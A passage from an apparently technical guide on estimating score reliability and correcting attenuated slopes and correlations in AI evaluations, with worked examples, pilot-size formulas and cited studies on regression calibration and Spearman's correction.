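Homan and colleagues also held the total number of ratings fixed and varied the number of items they were spread across. Using fewer items with more ratings each, in some cases as many as 100, worked better when the metric was mean absolute error. Using more items with fewer ratings each worked better when the metric was the number of items on which one model came closer than the other to the human ratings. Noise in an item's ratings always changes a model's absolute error on that item, but often doesn't change which model is closer.

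### How large a pilot to run

A pilot has to estimate the ICC well enough for the evaluator to plan the main study or correct its results. Mondal and colleagues give a large-sample formula for the standard error (SE) of the one-draw ICC, which they trace to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

SE² = 2(1 − ρ₁)²(1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)² / (NK(K − 1))

For 200 requests with three draws each and an ICC of 0.625, the standard error is 0.034, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.56 to 0.69. A pilot of 95 requests with three draws each would have a standard error of 0.05. The formula can also help decide how to spread a fixed number of draws. With 600 draws, 300 requests with two draws each do about as well as 200 with three, while 60 requests with ten draws each raise the standard error to 0.048. Many draws per request become worthwhile when reliability is low. At an ICC of 0.1, the standard error is 0.033 for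 60 requests with ten draws each, against 0.057 for 300 requests with two.

The formula assumes normally distributed scores with equal noise, so its intervals are too narrow for pass/fail data. For GPT-4.1 on the 99 LeetCode problems, it gives an interval of 0.72 to 0.84 around the ICC of 0.78. When Zhou and colleagues resampled the problems, they got 0.68 to 0.86. The pilot would have needed about two and a half times as many problems to get an interval as narrow as the formula's.

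They also tested small pilots directly by estimating the ICC from two or three runs on half of the problems and comparing it with the ICC of the other half. The average error was 0.09 to 0.11, and using all five runs on both halves reduced it only to 0.08. Most of the error therefore came from having just 50 problems.

A reasonable pilot thus has two or three draws on at least 100 items for graded scores, and at least 200 for pass/fail scores. The pilot need not cover the whole benchmark. For example, an evaluator with one draw for each of 2,000 requests can repeat 200 of them and apply the one-draw ICC to the rest. The 200 must be chosen at random, because repeating only the worst requests would change the between-item variance.

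### Why reliability does not carry over to another benchmark

Reliability falls when the items differ less from one another, as it did for the narrow category of requests in the invented case. The GAIA results show the same effect in real data. The noise column below is calculated from the between-question variances and ICCs that Mustahsan and colleagues report.

| Model and GAIA level | Accuracy | Variance between questions | Noise variance per run | ICC |
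|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.561 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 (hardest) | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 |

GPT-4o has its lowest ICC on Level 3, even though its scores are least noisy there. The ICC is low because GPT-4o fails nearly every question, so its true scores barely differ between questions. GPT-5's scores on the same questions are more than twice as noisy, but its ICC is twice as high because it reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the rise in ICC from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5 as a gain in consistency, but GPT-5's answers to a given question varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's.

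They also suggest using the ICC to choose between agents of equal accuracy. This works because the total variance of a pass/fail score depends only on the accuracy, so if two agents have the same accuracy on the same questions, the one with the higher ICC must have less noise.

Safety benchmarks are especially prone to the problem on Level 3, since a well-trained model refuses almost everything. Suppose that 95% of requests have a 2% chance of a harmful answer and the other 5% have a 30% chance. The noise variance is small, at 0.029, but the between-item variance is even smaller, at 0.004, so the ICC is about 0.11. With one draw per request, the estimated slope would be about a ninth of its true value, and a reliability of 0.8 would take 32 draws per request. An evaluator who used an ICC of 0.744 from another benchmark would barely correct the slope.

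With graded scores, an evaluator can sometimes reuse the noise variance σ_w² on a new set of requests, but not the ICC. If the same model, temperature and judge produce equally noisy scores on the new requests, the new between-item variance σ_b² is the variance of the new item means minus σ_w²/K. For example, the three-draw means in the narrow category have a variance of 3. Subtracting 3/3 leaves a between-item variance of 2, so the ICC of the three-draw mean is 0.667 instead of 0.833. The noise in pass/fail scores depends on each item's pass rate, so the noise variance can't be reused this way and a new pass/fail benchmark needs its own repeated samples.

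## Correcting the slope or the correlation

An evaluator who knows the reliability of the scores can correct the weakened slope by dividing it by that reliability. In the invented case, under the classical assumptions, this gives 0.40 / 0.833 = 0.48. The true slope is 0.60. The correction falls short because all three draws of a request share one wording, so it doesn't account for the noise from the wording.

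The division is the simplest case of regression calibration. The full procedure can also deal with covariates and with more than one noisy score.

### The two regressions

Regression calibration replaces an item's noisy score with the expected target value, given that score and the item's covariates. The covariates are the other predictors in the main regression, such as the category of a request, and the evaluator knows them without error. Keogh and White describe how to do this when the target values are unobservable but at least some items have a second replicate. Here, W₁ and W₂ are the replicates, Z is the covariates and Y is the outcome.

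1. Regress W₂ on W₁ and Z, which gives W₂ = μ + λW₁ + δZ plus scatter.
2. Use these coefficients to compute a fitted value, μ + λW₁ + δZ, for every item, including the items with only one replicate.
3. Run the main regression of Y with the fitted values in place of W₁.

An evaluator who wants only the slope of the noisy score can skip the fitted values, regress Y on W₁ and Z, and divide the resulting *naive slope* by λ.

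The first regression works because W₂ is the target value plus noise unrelated to W₁ or Z, so regressing W₂ on them gives, on average, the same coefficients as regressing the target value itself, but with more scatter. This regression requires the noise to be unrelated to the outcome, but not any particular shape for the distribution of scores.

With one predictor, the two routes give exactly the same slope. The fitted value is μ + λW₁, so

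cov(Y, μ + λW₁) / var(μ + λW₁) = λ cov(Y, W₁) / (λ² var(W₁)) = naive slope / λ

In the invented case, two draws of the same request have a covariance of 5 and each draw has a variance of 8, so λ is 5/8 = 0.625. If a request scores 4 points above average on its first draw, its expected agent score is 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 points above average, and its fitted chat score is 4 × 0.625 = 2.5 points above average. The corrected slope is the agent difference divided by the fitted chat difference, or 1.2/2.5 = 0.48.

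### More draws, and unequal numbers of draws

*mecor* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) describes an R package that carries out these steps. When items have more than two draws, its standard method regresses the mean of the later draws on the first. The extra draws help estimate λ, but the main regression still uses only the first draw, so reordering the draws changes the answer slightly. The package also offers a maximum likelihood method that uses the data more efficiently but makes more assumptions about their distribution. It is simpler to use each item's mean over all its draws as the predictor and calculate λ for that mean from the mean squares, as in 0.40 / 0.833.

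Averaging repeated samples does not by itself remove the bias. Hardin, Schmiediche and Carroll (2003) warn in *The regression-calibration method for fitting generalized linear models with additive measurement error* that researchers often substitute the mean of the replicates for the unknown true value and expect the bias to disappear. In the invented example, the evaluator averaged three draws and still measured 0.40 instead of 0.48.

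Some items may end up with fewer draws than others, for instance because the judge failed to return a score. If item i has k_i draws with mean M_i, and M is the mean of all the scores, Hardin and colleagues' formulas for the two variances become

σ_w² = Σ (W_ij − M_i)² / Σ (k_i − 1)

σ_b² = [Σ k_i(M_i − M)² − (N − 1)σ_w²] / ν, with ν = Σ k_i − Σ k_i² / Σ k_i

With K draws for every item, these formulas are the same as the earlier ones. When the number of draws varies, item i has the attenuation factor σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/k_i), where k_i is its number of draws. If half of the 200 requests have three draws and half have one, a score 3 points above average becomes a fitted value 2.5 points above average for a request with three draws and 1.9 points above for a request with one.

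Regressing on these unequally shrunken values can give the wrong slope. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, examine the same practice in economics, where researchers shrink noisy estimates of teachers' quality and use them as predictors. They show that the slope is reliably right only if the amount of shrinkage is unrelated to the outcome once the true value is held fixed. An evaluator could violate this condition by taking extra draws only in the categories where the agent is known to behave badly.

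Chen and colleagues recommend subtracting the average error variance instead:

slope = cov(Y, W) / (var(W) − average error variance)

In the invented case, the covariance is 0.40 × 6 = 2.4. When half the requests have three draws and half have one, the variance of the scores is 7 and the average error variance is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the slope is 2.4/(7 − 2) = 0.48. This estimate doesn't depend on how the amount of noise relates to the outcome. When every item has the same error variance, it equals the slope on the shrunken values.

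### Covariates and several noisy scores

The first regression must include every covariate in the main one, as the earlier comparison of cybercrime and fraud requests illustrates. Cybercrime requests had target values 2 points higher on average, but the category had no effect of its own on agent harm. Suppose the evaluator now scores each request twice, each time with three draws at a fresh wording, so that the two scores share no noise. With the category included, the first regression gives a λ of 3/5 and raises the fitted values of cybercrime requests by 0.8 points. The main regression on these fitted values then gives the true slope of 0.60 and no difference between the categories.

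If the evaluator leaves the category out of the first regression, λ is 4/6, because the difference between categories counts as signal. But the main regression still includes the category, so it estimates the slope only from differences within each category. The naive within-category slope is 0.36, and dividing it by 4/6 gives 0.54. The false difference of 0.48 points between the categories also remains, because the fitted values are only a rescaled copy of the noisy scores.

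When several scores are noisy, each one needs its own first regression, on the first replicates of all the scores and on all the covariates. The main regression then uses all the fitted values. Dividing each naive slope by its score's reliability does not work. In the earlier example with scores for harm and specificity, the naive slopes were 0.39 and 0.14 and the true ones 0.60 and 0.10. Each score had a reliability of 4/6, so dividing would give 0.58 and 0.21, and the slope for specificity would be about twice its true value. If the replicates capture all the noise, the fitted values give 0.60 and 0.10, because each first regression accounts for the correlation between the two scores.

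### Yes-or-no outcomes

For an outcome such as whether the agent carried out a request, evaluators usually fit a logistic regression, whose slope is the change in the log odds of a yes per point of the predictor. Regression calibration is then only approximately right. How close it comes depends on how curved the model is and how large the noise is, as *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) notes. Keogh and White mention a closer approximation, which in the present notation is

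naive slope ≈ βλ / √(1 + 0.35β²v)

Here v is the variance of target values among items with the same observed score. Dividing by λ alone leaves out the square root. With three draws per request, v is 5 × (1 − 0.833) = 0.83. If the true logistic slope is 0.48, dividing by λ gives 0.46, close enough for most purposes. With one draw per request and a true slope of 1.5, dividing by λ gives 0.96, about a third too low.

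The review *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that regression calibration has outperformed two other corrections in logistic models when the association and the noise are moderate and the event is rare. Harmful actions by a well-trained agent are often rare, so this approximate method may work fairly well in safety evaluations.

*Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* (Rutter, Millard and colleagues, 2023) includes an example where the method gives a large correction. The data come from UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 adults, some of whom came back for repeat measurements. The example is C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation in the blood. Repeat tests of 16,549 people gave an ICC of 0.29, so one blood test is a poor guide to a person's usual level. Rutter and colleagues then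 estimated how CRP relates to death from any cause among 317,917 participants. They used a Cox model, which describes how the death rate changes with each predictor, and adjusted for age, smoking, body mass index and other covariates.

| Correction | Death rate ratio per extra mg/L of CRP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.029 | 1.028 to 1.031 |
| Division by the ICC | 1.107 | 1.099 to 1.116 |
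| Regression calibration | 1.119 | 1.095 to 1.143 |
| Regression calibration, also for body mass index and smoking | 1.118 | 1.095 to 1.142 |

Each extra milligram per litre was associated with a death rate about 3% higher before correction and 11 to 12% higher after it. The uncorrected interval was very narrow and did not indicate that the estimate could be so far off.

Both methods divide the logarithm of the ratio, but regression calibration implies a λ of about 0.25, below the ICC of 0.29. The covariates probably explain the gap. Body mass index, for example, accounts for some of the true variation in CRP, so people with similar covariates differ less in their true CRP. Correcting body mass index and smoking as well made almost no difference, since their ICCs were high, at 0.93 and 0.85.

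The repeat visits came roughly three to five years after the first, so lasting changes in a person's CRP also counted as noise. An evaluator who collects the second replicate after the developer has updated the model would likewise count the effects of the update as noise.

### One replicate as an instrument for another

Economists often deal with a noisy predictor by using an *instrumental variable*. This is a second variable that is related to the target value but not to the noise in the predictor or to the scatter in the outcome. A second replicate meets these conditions if its noise is independent. The estimate of the slope is

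cov(Y, W₂) / cov(W₁, W₂)

For single draws in the invented case, this ratio is 2.4/5 = 0.48, the same as before. The results match because dividing the numerator and denominator by var(W₂) turns the numerator into the naive slope of Y on the second replicate and the denominator into λ from a regression of the first replicate on the second. Using one replicate as an instrument for another is therefore regression calibration with the two replicates swapped.

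An instrument doesn't need to be on the same scale as the score. If a second judge grades harm from 1 to 5, its grades can serve as an instrument for the 0-to-10 score, though not as W₂ in regression calibration, because λ would be in the wrong units. The second judge has to grade separate draws, since two grades of the same output share that output's sampling noise.

### Slopes per standard deviation

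Researchers often standardise a predictor, so that its slope is the change in the outcome per standard deviation of the score. Noise shrinks this slope by √λ and not by λ. Noise flattens the slope per point, but it also makes the standard deviation larger, so each standard deviation covers more points:

naive slope × SD(W) = βλ × SD(X)/√λ = √λ × β × SD(X)

In the invented case, the naive slope per standard deviation is 0.40 × 2.45 = 0.98. For the noise-free score at the same wording, it is 0.48 × 2.24 = 1.07. Dividing 0.98 by √0.833 gives 1.07, whereas dividing by 0.833 gives 1.18, which is 10% too high. Keogh and White note that the square-root correction also applies approximately when the predictor is a quantile group, such as which fifth of the scores an item falls in.

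Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, show how badly the usual corrections can go wrong for traits with no natural scale, such as political knowledge, which political scientists routinely standardise. In one example, they use a 2024 US election survey to examine whether people who know more about politics feel a stronger duty to vote. The survey measured knowledge with four factual questions and duty on a seven-point scale. Among 3,059 respondents, the uncorrected slope was 0.42 points of duty per standard deviation of knowledge.

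Jerzak and Jessee corrected the slope by splitting the four questions into two pairs and giving each respondent a standardised score on each pair. The correlation between the two scores estimates λ for one pair. They divided the slope for each pair by the square root of this correlation, averaged the two results, and took the median over the possible splits. The corrected slope was 0.62.

Using one pair as an ordinary instrument for the other gave an average slope of 1.27, about twice the corrected value. The instrument formula undoes shrinkage by a factor of λ, but the slope of a standardised score shrinks only by a factor of √λ. Multiplying the result by the square root of the correlation removes this overcorrection. For one of the splits, the correlation was 0.25, which gives 1.27 × √0.25 ≈ 0.64, close to the corrected value.

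Harm scores from 0 to 10 already have a usable scale, so an evaluator can avoid the complication by correcting the slope per point before converting it. The conversion should use the estimated standard deviation of the target values (2.24 in the invented example), not that of the observed scores.

### Correlations

A correlation needs the reliability of both scores:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of W × reliability of Y)

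Suppose the agent scores in the invented case have a variance of 4, which makes their correlation with the three-draw chat means 0.49. Suppose also that a single agent run has a reliability of 0.6, estimated from repeated runs. The corrected correlation is then 0.49 / √(0.833 × 0.6) = 0.69. Unlike the slope correction, this one requires repeated agent runs. If either reliability estimate is too uncertain, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, as Li and Ni found.

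In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used this correction to test whether noise could explain a model's poor results. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. They asked each of four models five times to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario, and averaged its five answers. For each scenario, they then correlated each model's averaged estimates with the survey averages across societies.

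To estimate a model's reliability, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the mean of its first two answers with the mean of its third and fourth, then used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of a mean of five answers. They did the same with two halves of the survey respondents. About a fifth of the variance between societies in the survey averages was sampling noise. The table gives averages over the scenarios.

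| Model | Reliability of the model's five-answer mean | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The corrected correlations are still low, so random noise was not the main reason for the models' poor results. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most consistent answers but had the lowest correlation with the survey. GPT-5.4 was the least consistent, and after correction it moved from just behind GPT-5 to just ahead of it. The corrected averages leave out three scenarios for GPT-5 and one each for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because the model's reliability in those scenarios was not positive.

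All five answers came from the same English prompt, so the corrected figures measure how well the models do with that prompt. In a smaller test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, prompts in the local languages raised the average observed correlations by 0.04 to 0.12, which is as large as the effect of correcting for noise.

### Intervals for corrected results

A corrected slope is uncertain both because the naive slope is an estimate and because λ is. The *delta method*, a standard approximation for functions of estimates, combines the two. If they are independent, their relative errors add as squares:

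(SE of corrected slope / corrected slope)² ≈ (SE of naive slope / naive slope)² + (SE of λ / λ)²

The second term is often small. Keogh and White studied dietary fibre and bowel cancer in 1,527 people, of whom 399 had a repeat food diary. The correction changed the log odds ratio from −0.193 to −0.286. The corrected estimate's 95% interval was −0.488 to −0.085 when they treated λ as known, and −0.490 to −0.082 when they allowed for its uncertainty. Dividing by a known λ multiplies the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the correction provides no new evidence that a relationship exists.

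The second term matters more when the main study is large and the repeated subset is small. Suppose an evaluator has one chat draw for each of 2,000 requests and takes three draws for 200 of them, with the same variances as in the invented case. The naive slope is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.014, and λ is 0.625 with a standard error of 0.034. Treating λ as known gives a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.52 for the corrected slope. Including the uncertainty in λ widens it to 0.41 to 0.55. Neither interval includes the true slope of 0.60, because the correction doesn't account for the noise from the wording.

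The delta method gives a symmetric interval, although dividing by an uncertain number tends to produce a longer tail on the high side. *Fieller's method* allows for this. It keeps every candidate slope β for which the naive slope minus βλ is not significantly different from zero. Rutter and colleagues use a version of it for division by the ICC. With b for the naive slope, and with b and λ independent, the ends of the interval are

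(bλ ± √(b²λ² − f₀f₂)) / f₂, with f₀ = b² − 1.96² var(b) and f₂ = λ² − 1.96² var(λ)

For the 2,000 requests, this gives 0.416 to 0.555, while the delta method gives 0.411 to 0.549. The independence assumption is reasonable here because only a tenth of the requests have repeats. If every request has repeats, as in the original data set of 200, the errors in b and λ can be correlated.

The *bootstrap* accounts for this correlation automatically. The evaluator picks a new set of items at random from the originals, with replacement, keeps all the draws of each chosen item together, and repeats both regressions on the new set. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the corrected slopes forms the interval. Rutter and colleagues used 10,000 rounds for regression calibration. When only some items have repeats, Nab and colleagues resample them separately from the rest, so that every round has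 the same number of repeated items.

The evaluator should never resample the draws within an item, because this treats the item's observed mean as its true value and counts the noise already in that mean as signal. In the invented case, the estimated variance between items would rise from 5 to 6 on average, and the corrected slopes would centre on 2.4/6 = 0.40, which is the uncorrected value. Resampling the items first and then the draws within them causes the same problem.

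If items come in families, such as several requests built from one template, the evaluator should resample whole families rather than individual items. Eriksson and colleagues tried both on another of their results, the ratio of the differences between societies in a model's estimates to those in the survey. For GPT-5 the ratio was 0.49, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.57 when they resampled the 150 scenarios individually. The scenarios came from only 15 behaviours, each placed in ten situations, and resampling whole behaviours widened the interval to 0.38 to 0.62.

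## When reliability is too uncertain to divide by

In the invented case, dividing by 0.833 is safe because 200 requests with three draws each are enough to estimate that reliability to within about 0.04. Dividing can fail badly when the items barely differ. Suppose the evaluator has only 50 requests, with a between-item variance of 0.25 instead of 5 and the same sampling variance of 3 per draw. The three-draw means have a reliability of 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. If the true slope at these wordings is still 0.48, the naive slope is about 0.096, and dividing by 0.2 would recover 0.48.

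But the evaluator has to estimate the reliability of 0.2 from the mean squares. MSB is 3.75 on average and MSW is 3, so the estimate depends on a difference of 0.75. With 50 requests, the standard error of MSB alone is 0.76. In the table, only MSB varies, while MSW stays at 3 and the naive slope at 0.096.

| MSB | Estimated reliability | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 3.75 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
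| 3.30 | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| 3.06 | 0.02 | 4.90 |
| 2.90 | −0.03 | −2.78 |

All five values of MSB are ordinary results, and the noise satisfies every classical assumption. The corrected slope grows without bound in magnitude as the estimated reliability approaches zero, and its sign flips when that estimate crosses zero.

### Impossible correlations in real data

Li and Ni encountered this failure with two scores for how hard an image is for a neural network to learn. They used CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, with about 500 training images per class. One score, EL2N, is the size of the network's error on an image early in training. The other, dynamic uncertainty, is how much the network's probability for the correct class fluctuates during training. They averaged each score over two training runs with different random seeds and correlated the averaged scores within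 each class. They then estimated the scores' reliabilities from the same two runs and used them to apply Spearman's correction.

In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation. The largest was about 24,000. The formula gives no usable answer when the product of the two reliabilities is zero or negative, so Li and Ni's code sets a minimum of one billionth for that product. The largest values probably come from classes where this minimum applied.

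Unstable division is probably only part of the explanation for the 70 classes. In 97 classes, both reliabilities passed a lenient test of whether they were above zero. Two scores from the same run also share some of that run's errors, which inflates their correlation. The true correlation also seems to be high. When Li and Ni used all 50,000 images and took the two scores from different runs, the observed correlation was 0.64, and Spearman's formula raised it to between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on the runs used. If the true correlation is near 0.9, a small overcorrection is enough to push the estimate above 1. Li and Ni present the per-class figures only to illustrate the failure.

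### Why separate samples do not help

Li and Ni prove that the corrected correlation has infinite mean squared error even when the evaluator computes the correlation from one set of runs and the reliabilities from another. Throwing out every case with a negative reliability estimate doesn't make the error finite.

The squared corrected correlation is the squared observed correlation divided by both estimated reliabilities. The second estimate is below 1, so dividing by it only makes the result larger, and we need to consider only the first in the proof. With separate runs, the observed correlation is independent of the noise in the first estimate, so it remains to determine whether 1/(first estimated reliability) has a finite average.

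The reciprocal of the estimated reliability has no finite average if estimates can fall arbitrarily close to zero often enough. An estimate lands between 0.005 and 0.01 about half as often as between 0.01 and 0.02, because the interval is half as wide, but its reciprocal is about twice as large. Both intervals therefore add about the same amount to the average. Each further halving adds a similar amount, so the sum grows without bound. This holds for any noise distribution, normal or not, in which the probability of an estimate landing in a small interval just above zero is at least proportional to the interval's width.

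The problem is worse for a slope than for a correlation, because the evaluator divides a slope by the reliability rather than by a square root. By the same argument, even the average size of the corrected slope is infinite.

Clipping impossible correlations to 1 or −1 makes the error finite, but it pulls the estimates towards those extremes. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, with 50 items and a true correlation of 0.4, the clipped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 without correction.

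The problem becomes less serious as the number of items grows, because reliability estimates near zero become very rare. For three draws and a true reliability of 0.2, the F distribution that Li and Ni use implies that the estimate is zero or negative about 20% of the time with 50 items, 4% with 200 and 0.2% with 500. The mean squared error is still infinite with 500 items, but an evaluator is unlikely ever to see the near-zero estimates that make it infinite.

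### Testing before correcting

Li and Ni propose a rule that corrects a correlation only when the data show that both scores contain some signal.

1. Compute MSB/MSW for each score from its K replicates.
2. Compare each ratio with the value that it would exceed only 10% of the time if the items did not truly differ. This is an F-test. With three replicates, the cut-off is 1.36 for 50 items, 1.24 for 100 and 1.10 for 500.
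3. If either ratio falls short, report the observed correlation and state that it is uncorrected.
4. If both pass, replace each estimated reliability with a 90% upper confidence bound, 1 − (1 − estimate)/q. Here q is the upper 10% point of the F distribution with the two degrees of freedom swapped, which is 1.39 for 50 items with three replicates and 1.11 for 500.
5. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut the result back to 1 or −1 if it goes beyond.

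Using upper bounds on the reliabilities makes the correction deliberately conservative. If scores and noise are normally distributed, there is at least an 80% chance that the corrected correlation is no larger than it would be with the true reliabilities. The test also limits the size of the correction, which can multiply the correlation by at most 2.12 with 50 items and three replicates.

Li and Ni's baseline simulation has 50 items, three replicates, a reliability of 0.2 for both three-replicate means, and a true correlation of 0.4. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these settings. The *bootstrap floor* is an alternative method that never divides by a reliability below a chosen minimum. To choose the minimum, it simulates data like the evaluator's own and picks whichever of eight candidates gives the smallest error.

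| Setting | Runs left uncorrected by the rule | Error, no correction | Error, clipped correction | Error, bootstrap floor | Error, test-then-correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 87% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 100 items | 75% | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 500 items | 12% | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.048 |
| True correlation of 0 | 87% | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| True correlation of 0.8 | 86% | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
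| Reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 | 42% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The rule more than halves the error with 500 items, but with 50 it mostly just avoids making the error worse. That is a modest benefit, because the uncorrected correlation is poor. It averages about 0.08 when the true value is 0.4, and this bias accounts for nearly all of its error of 0.12. Even the runs that pass the test don't recover the true correlation, because the right correction would multiply the observed value by 5 and the rule multiplies it by at most 2.12.

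This caution does the most harm when the true correlation is large, because there is then more bias to remove. At a true correlation of 0.8, the bootstrap floor has an error of 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the rule, and even the clipped correction has a smaller error than the rule. But an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the correlation is large, and at a true correlation of zero the bootstrap floor has about six times the rule's error.

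Li and Ni also removed parts of the rule to see which mattered. With 20 items and a reliability of 0.1, dropping the test raised the error from 0.185 to 0.471. With 500 items and a reliability of 0.2, dropping the test did not raise the error, but dividing by the estimates instead of the upper bounds raised it from 0.046 to 0.063.

Some researchers use a fixed cut-off for reliability instead of a test. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) measured how much small edits inside a language model change its performance, and called an effect "unresolvable" if its reliability was below 0.3. They rightly add that a small correlation between such an effect and another variable is not evidence that the two are unrelated. But a fixed cut-off does not adjust for the number of items. With three replicates, an estimated reliability has to exceed about 0.26 to pass Li and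 Ni's test with 50 items, but only about 0.09 with 500. A cut-off of 0.3 would have ruled out most of the corrections that halved the error in the 500-item simulation.

### Bias against variance

Epidemiologists describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. The uncorrected slope is too small but fairly stable, while the corrected slope is about right on average but varies more from one data set to the next. Nab (2023), in *Correction methods for measurement error in epidemiologic research*, compares the two by mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. If λ is known exactly and the naive slope has variance v, the errors are

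uncorrected: (1 − λ)²β² + v

corrected: v/λ²

Setting these equal shows that correction reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) only if the expected naive slope is more than √((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)) standard errors from zero. This threshold is 3.3 standard errors for a λ of 0.833 and 1.2 for a λ of 0.2. It is higher when scores are more reliable because the naive slope then has less bias to remove. In the invented case, if the agent scores have a variance of 4, the naive slope of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.05, so it is 8 standard errors from zero. Correction reduces the typical error in estimating the single-wording slope of 0.48 from about 0.09 to 0.06.

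Correction can therefore make an estimate worse even when the reliability is fairly high. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, simulated the relationship between blood pressure and kidney function, with a reliability of 0.625 and three replicate readings to estimate the noise. With 125 people, the mean squared error was 0.015 for the uncorrected slope and 0.026 for the corrected one. The formulas above give almost the same two figures even though they treat λ as known, so uncertainty in λ contributed little to the difference. The uncorrected slope was too imprecise for correction to help, at about 1.25 standard errors from zero.

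Uncertainty in λ matters when reliability is low and the sample is small. In a simulation by Nab with 20 people and a reliability of 0.3, the mean squared error was 6 without correction and 211 with it. Nab estimated λ by comparing the noisy measure with an error-free one rather than from replicates, but the correction divides by λ in the same way. Regression calibration generally performed poorly with reliability below 0.2 and fewer than 150 people.

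Nab also gives an example from a real study of energy expenditure and lean body mass. The volunteers wore an activity monitor, which served as the reference, and filled in a questionnaire whose results correlated with the monitor's at only 0.10.

| Measure of energy expenditure | Change in lean mass per extra 1,000 kcal a day (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 3.2 | 1.8 to 4.7 |
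| Questionnaire, uncorrected | −0.7 | −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Questionnaire, corrected | −18.7 | −56.6 to 19.2 (delta method) |
| Questionnaire, corrected | −18.7 | −270.0 to 217.2 (bootstrap) |

The uncorrected estimate is much closer to the monitor's result than the corrected one, but its narrow interval excludes 3.2, while both corrected intervals include it. Nab and Groenwold found the same pattern in simulations that varied the sample size. The 95% intervals around the uncorrected slope contained the true value in only 45 to 91% of runs, and that share fell as the sample grew. For the corrected intervals, it stayed at 95%.

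### Reporting the uncorrected value

When a reliability fails the test, there is a good case for reporting the uncorrected value, because it has the smaller expected error in most of the low-reliability simulations. Under classical error with one noisy predictor, readers also know the direction of its bias. Li and Ni tried giving an interval for the true correlation instead, but at a reliability of 0.2 the interval's average width was about 1.9, nearly the full range from −1 to 1.

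Readers may wrongly conclude from a correlation of 0.08 that two behaviours are nearly unrelated. An evaluator who reports that a model's harmful behaviour in chat barely predicts its harmful behaviour as an agent should give the reliability next to the correlation and say whether the data could have shown a strong relationship if one existed.

Researchers can sometimes answer that question without correcting anything. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) added meaningless text to benchmark questions and found that the resulting changes in accuracy on each question were uncorrelated across models. On one benchmark, the average correlation was 0.00, with a 95% interval of −0.02 to 0.02. Even if the changes had a reliability of only 0.2 for every model, a true average correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as about 0.06, well outside that interval. This comparison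 supports their conclusion better than a corrected value would, because dividing zero by any reliability gives zero.

### The test in the invented case

The original 200 requests pass easily, with a mean-square ratio of 18/3 = 6 against a cut-off of about 1.17 for 200 items with three draws. Using the upper confidence bound for their reliability, 0.86, would change the slope from 0.48 to 0.47. The 50 requests with a reliability of 0.2 would usually fail, because their expected ratio is 1.25 and the cut-off for 50 items is 1.36. Li and Ni wrote their rule for correlations, which require both scores to pass, but a slope depends only on the reliability of the predictor.

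Passing the F-test is weak reassurance when the ratio is close to the cut-off. With 200 items, a ratio of 1.17 corresponds to an estimated reliability of about 0.14, and dividing by that would multiply the slope by about seven. The test also assumes normally distributed scores. In the earlier example of a well-trained model, 95% of requests had a 2% chance of a harmful answer and the rest had a 30% chance. Nearly all the signal in 200 such requests would come from about 10 of them, so the reliability would be much less certain than the test assumes.

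### Signs of trouble

A reliability estimate at or below zero is the clearest sign that reliability is too uncertain to divide by. A corrected correlation above 1 is another, although researchers sometimes read it as proof that two tests measure the same thing. In *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, Moss (2019) gives the example of two self-image questionnaires that 488 schoolchildren answered. The observed correlation was 0.57 and the reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation was 1.03. Allowing for the uncertainty in all three numbers, Moss found that the data were compatible with any true correlation from 0.84 to 1. The usual interval, which treats the reliabilities as known, started at 0.92. In Moss's simulations, the usual intervals contained the true correlation far too rarely when samples were smaller than 200.

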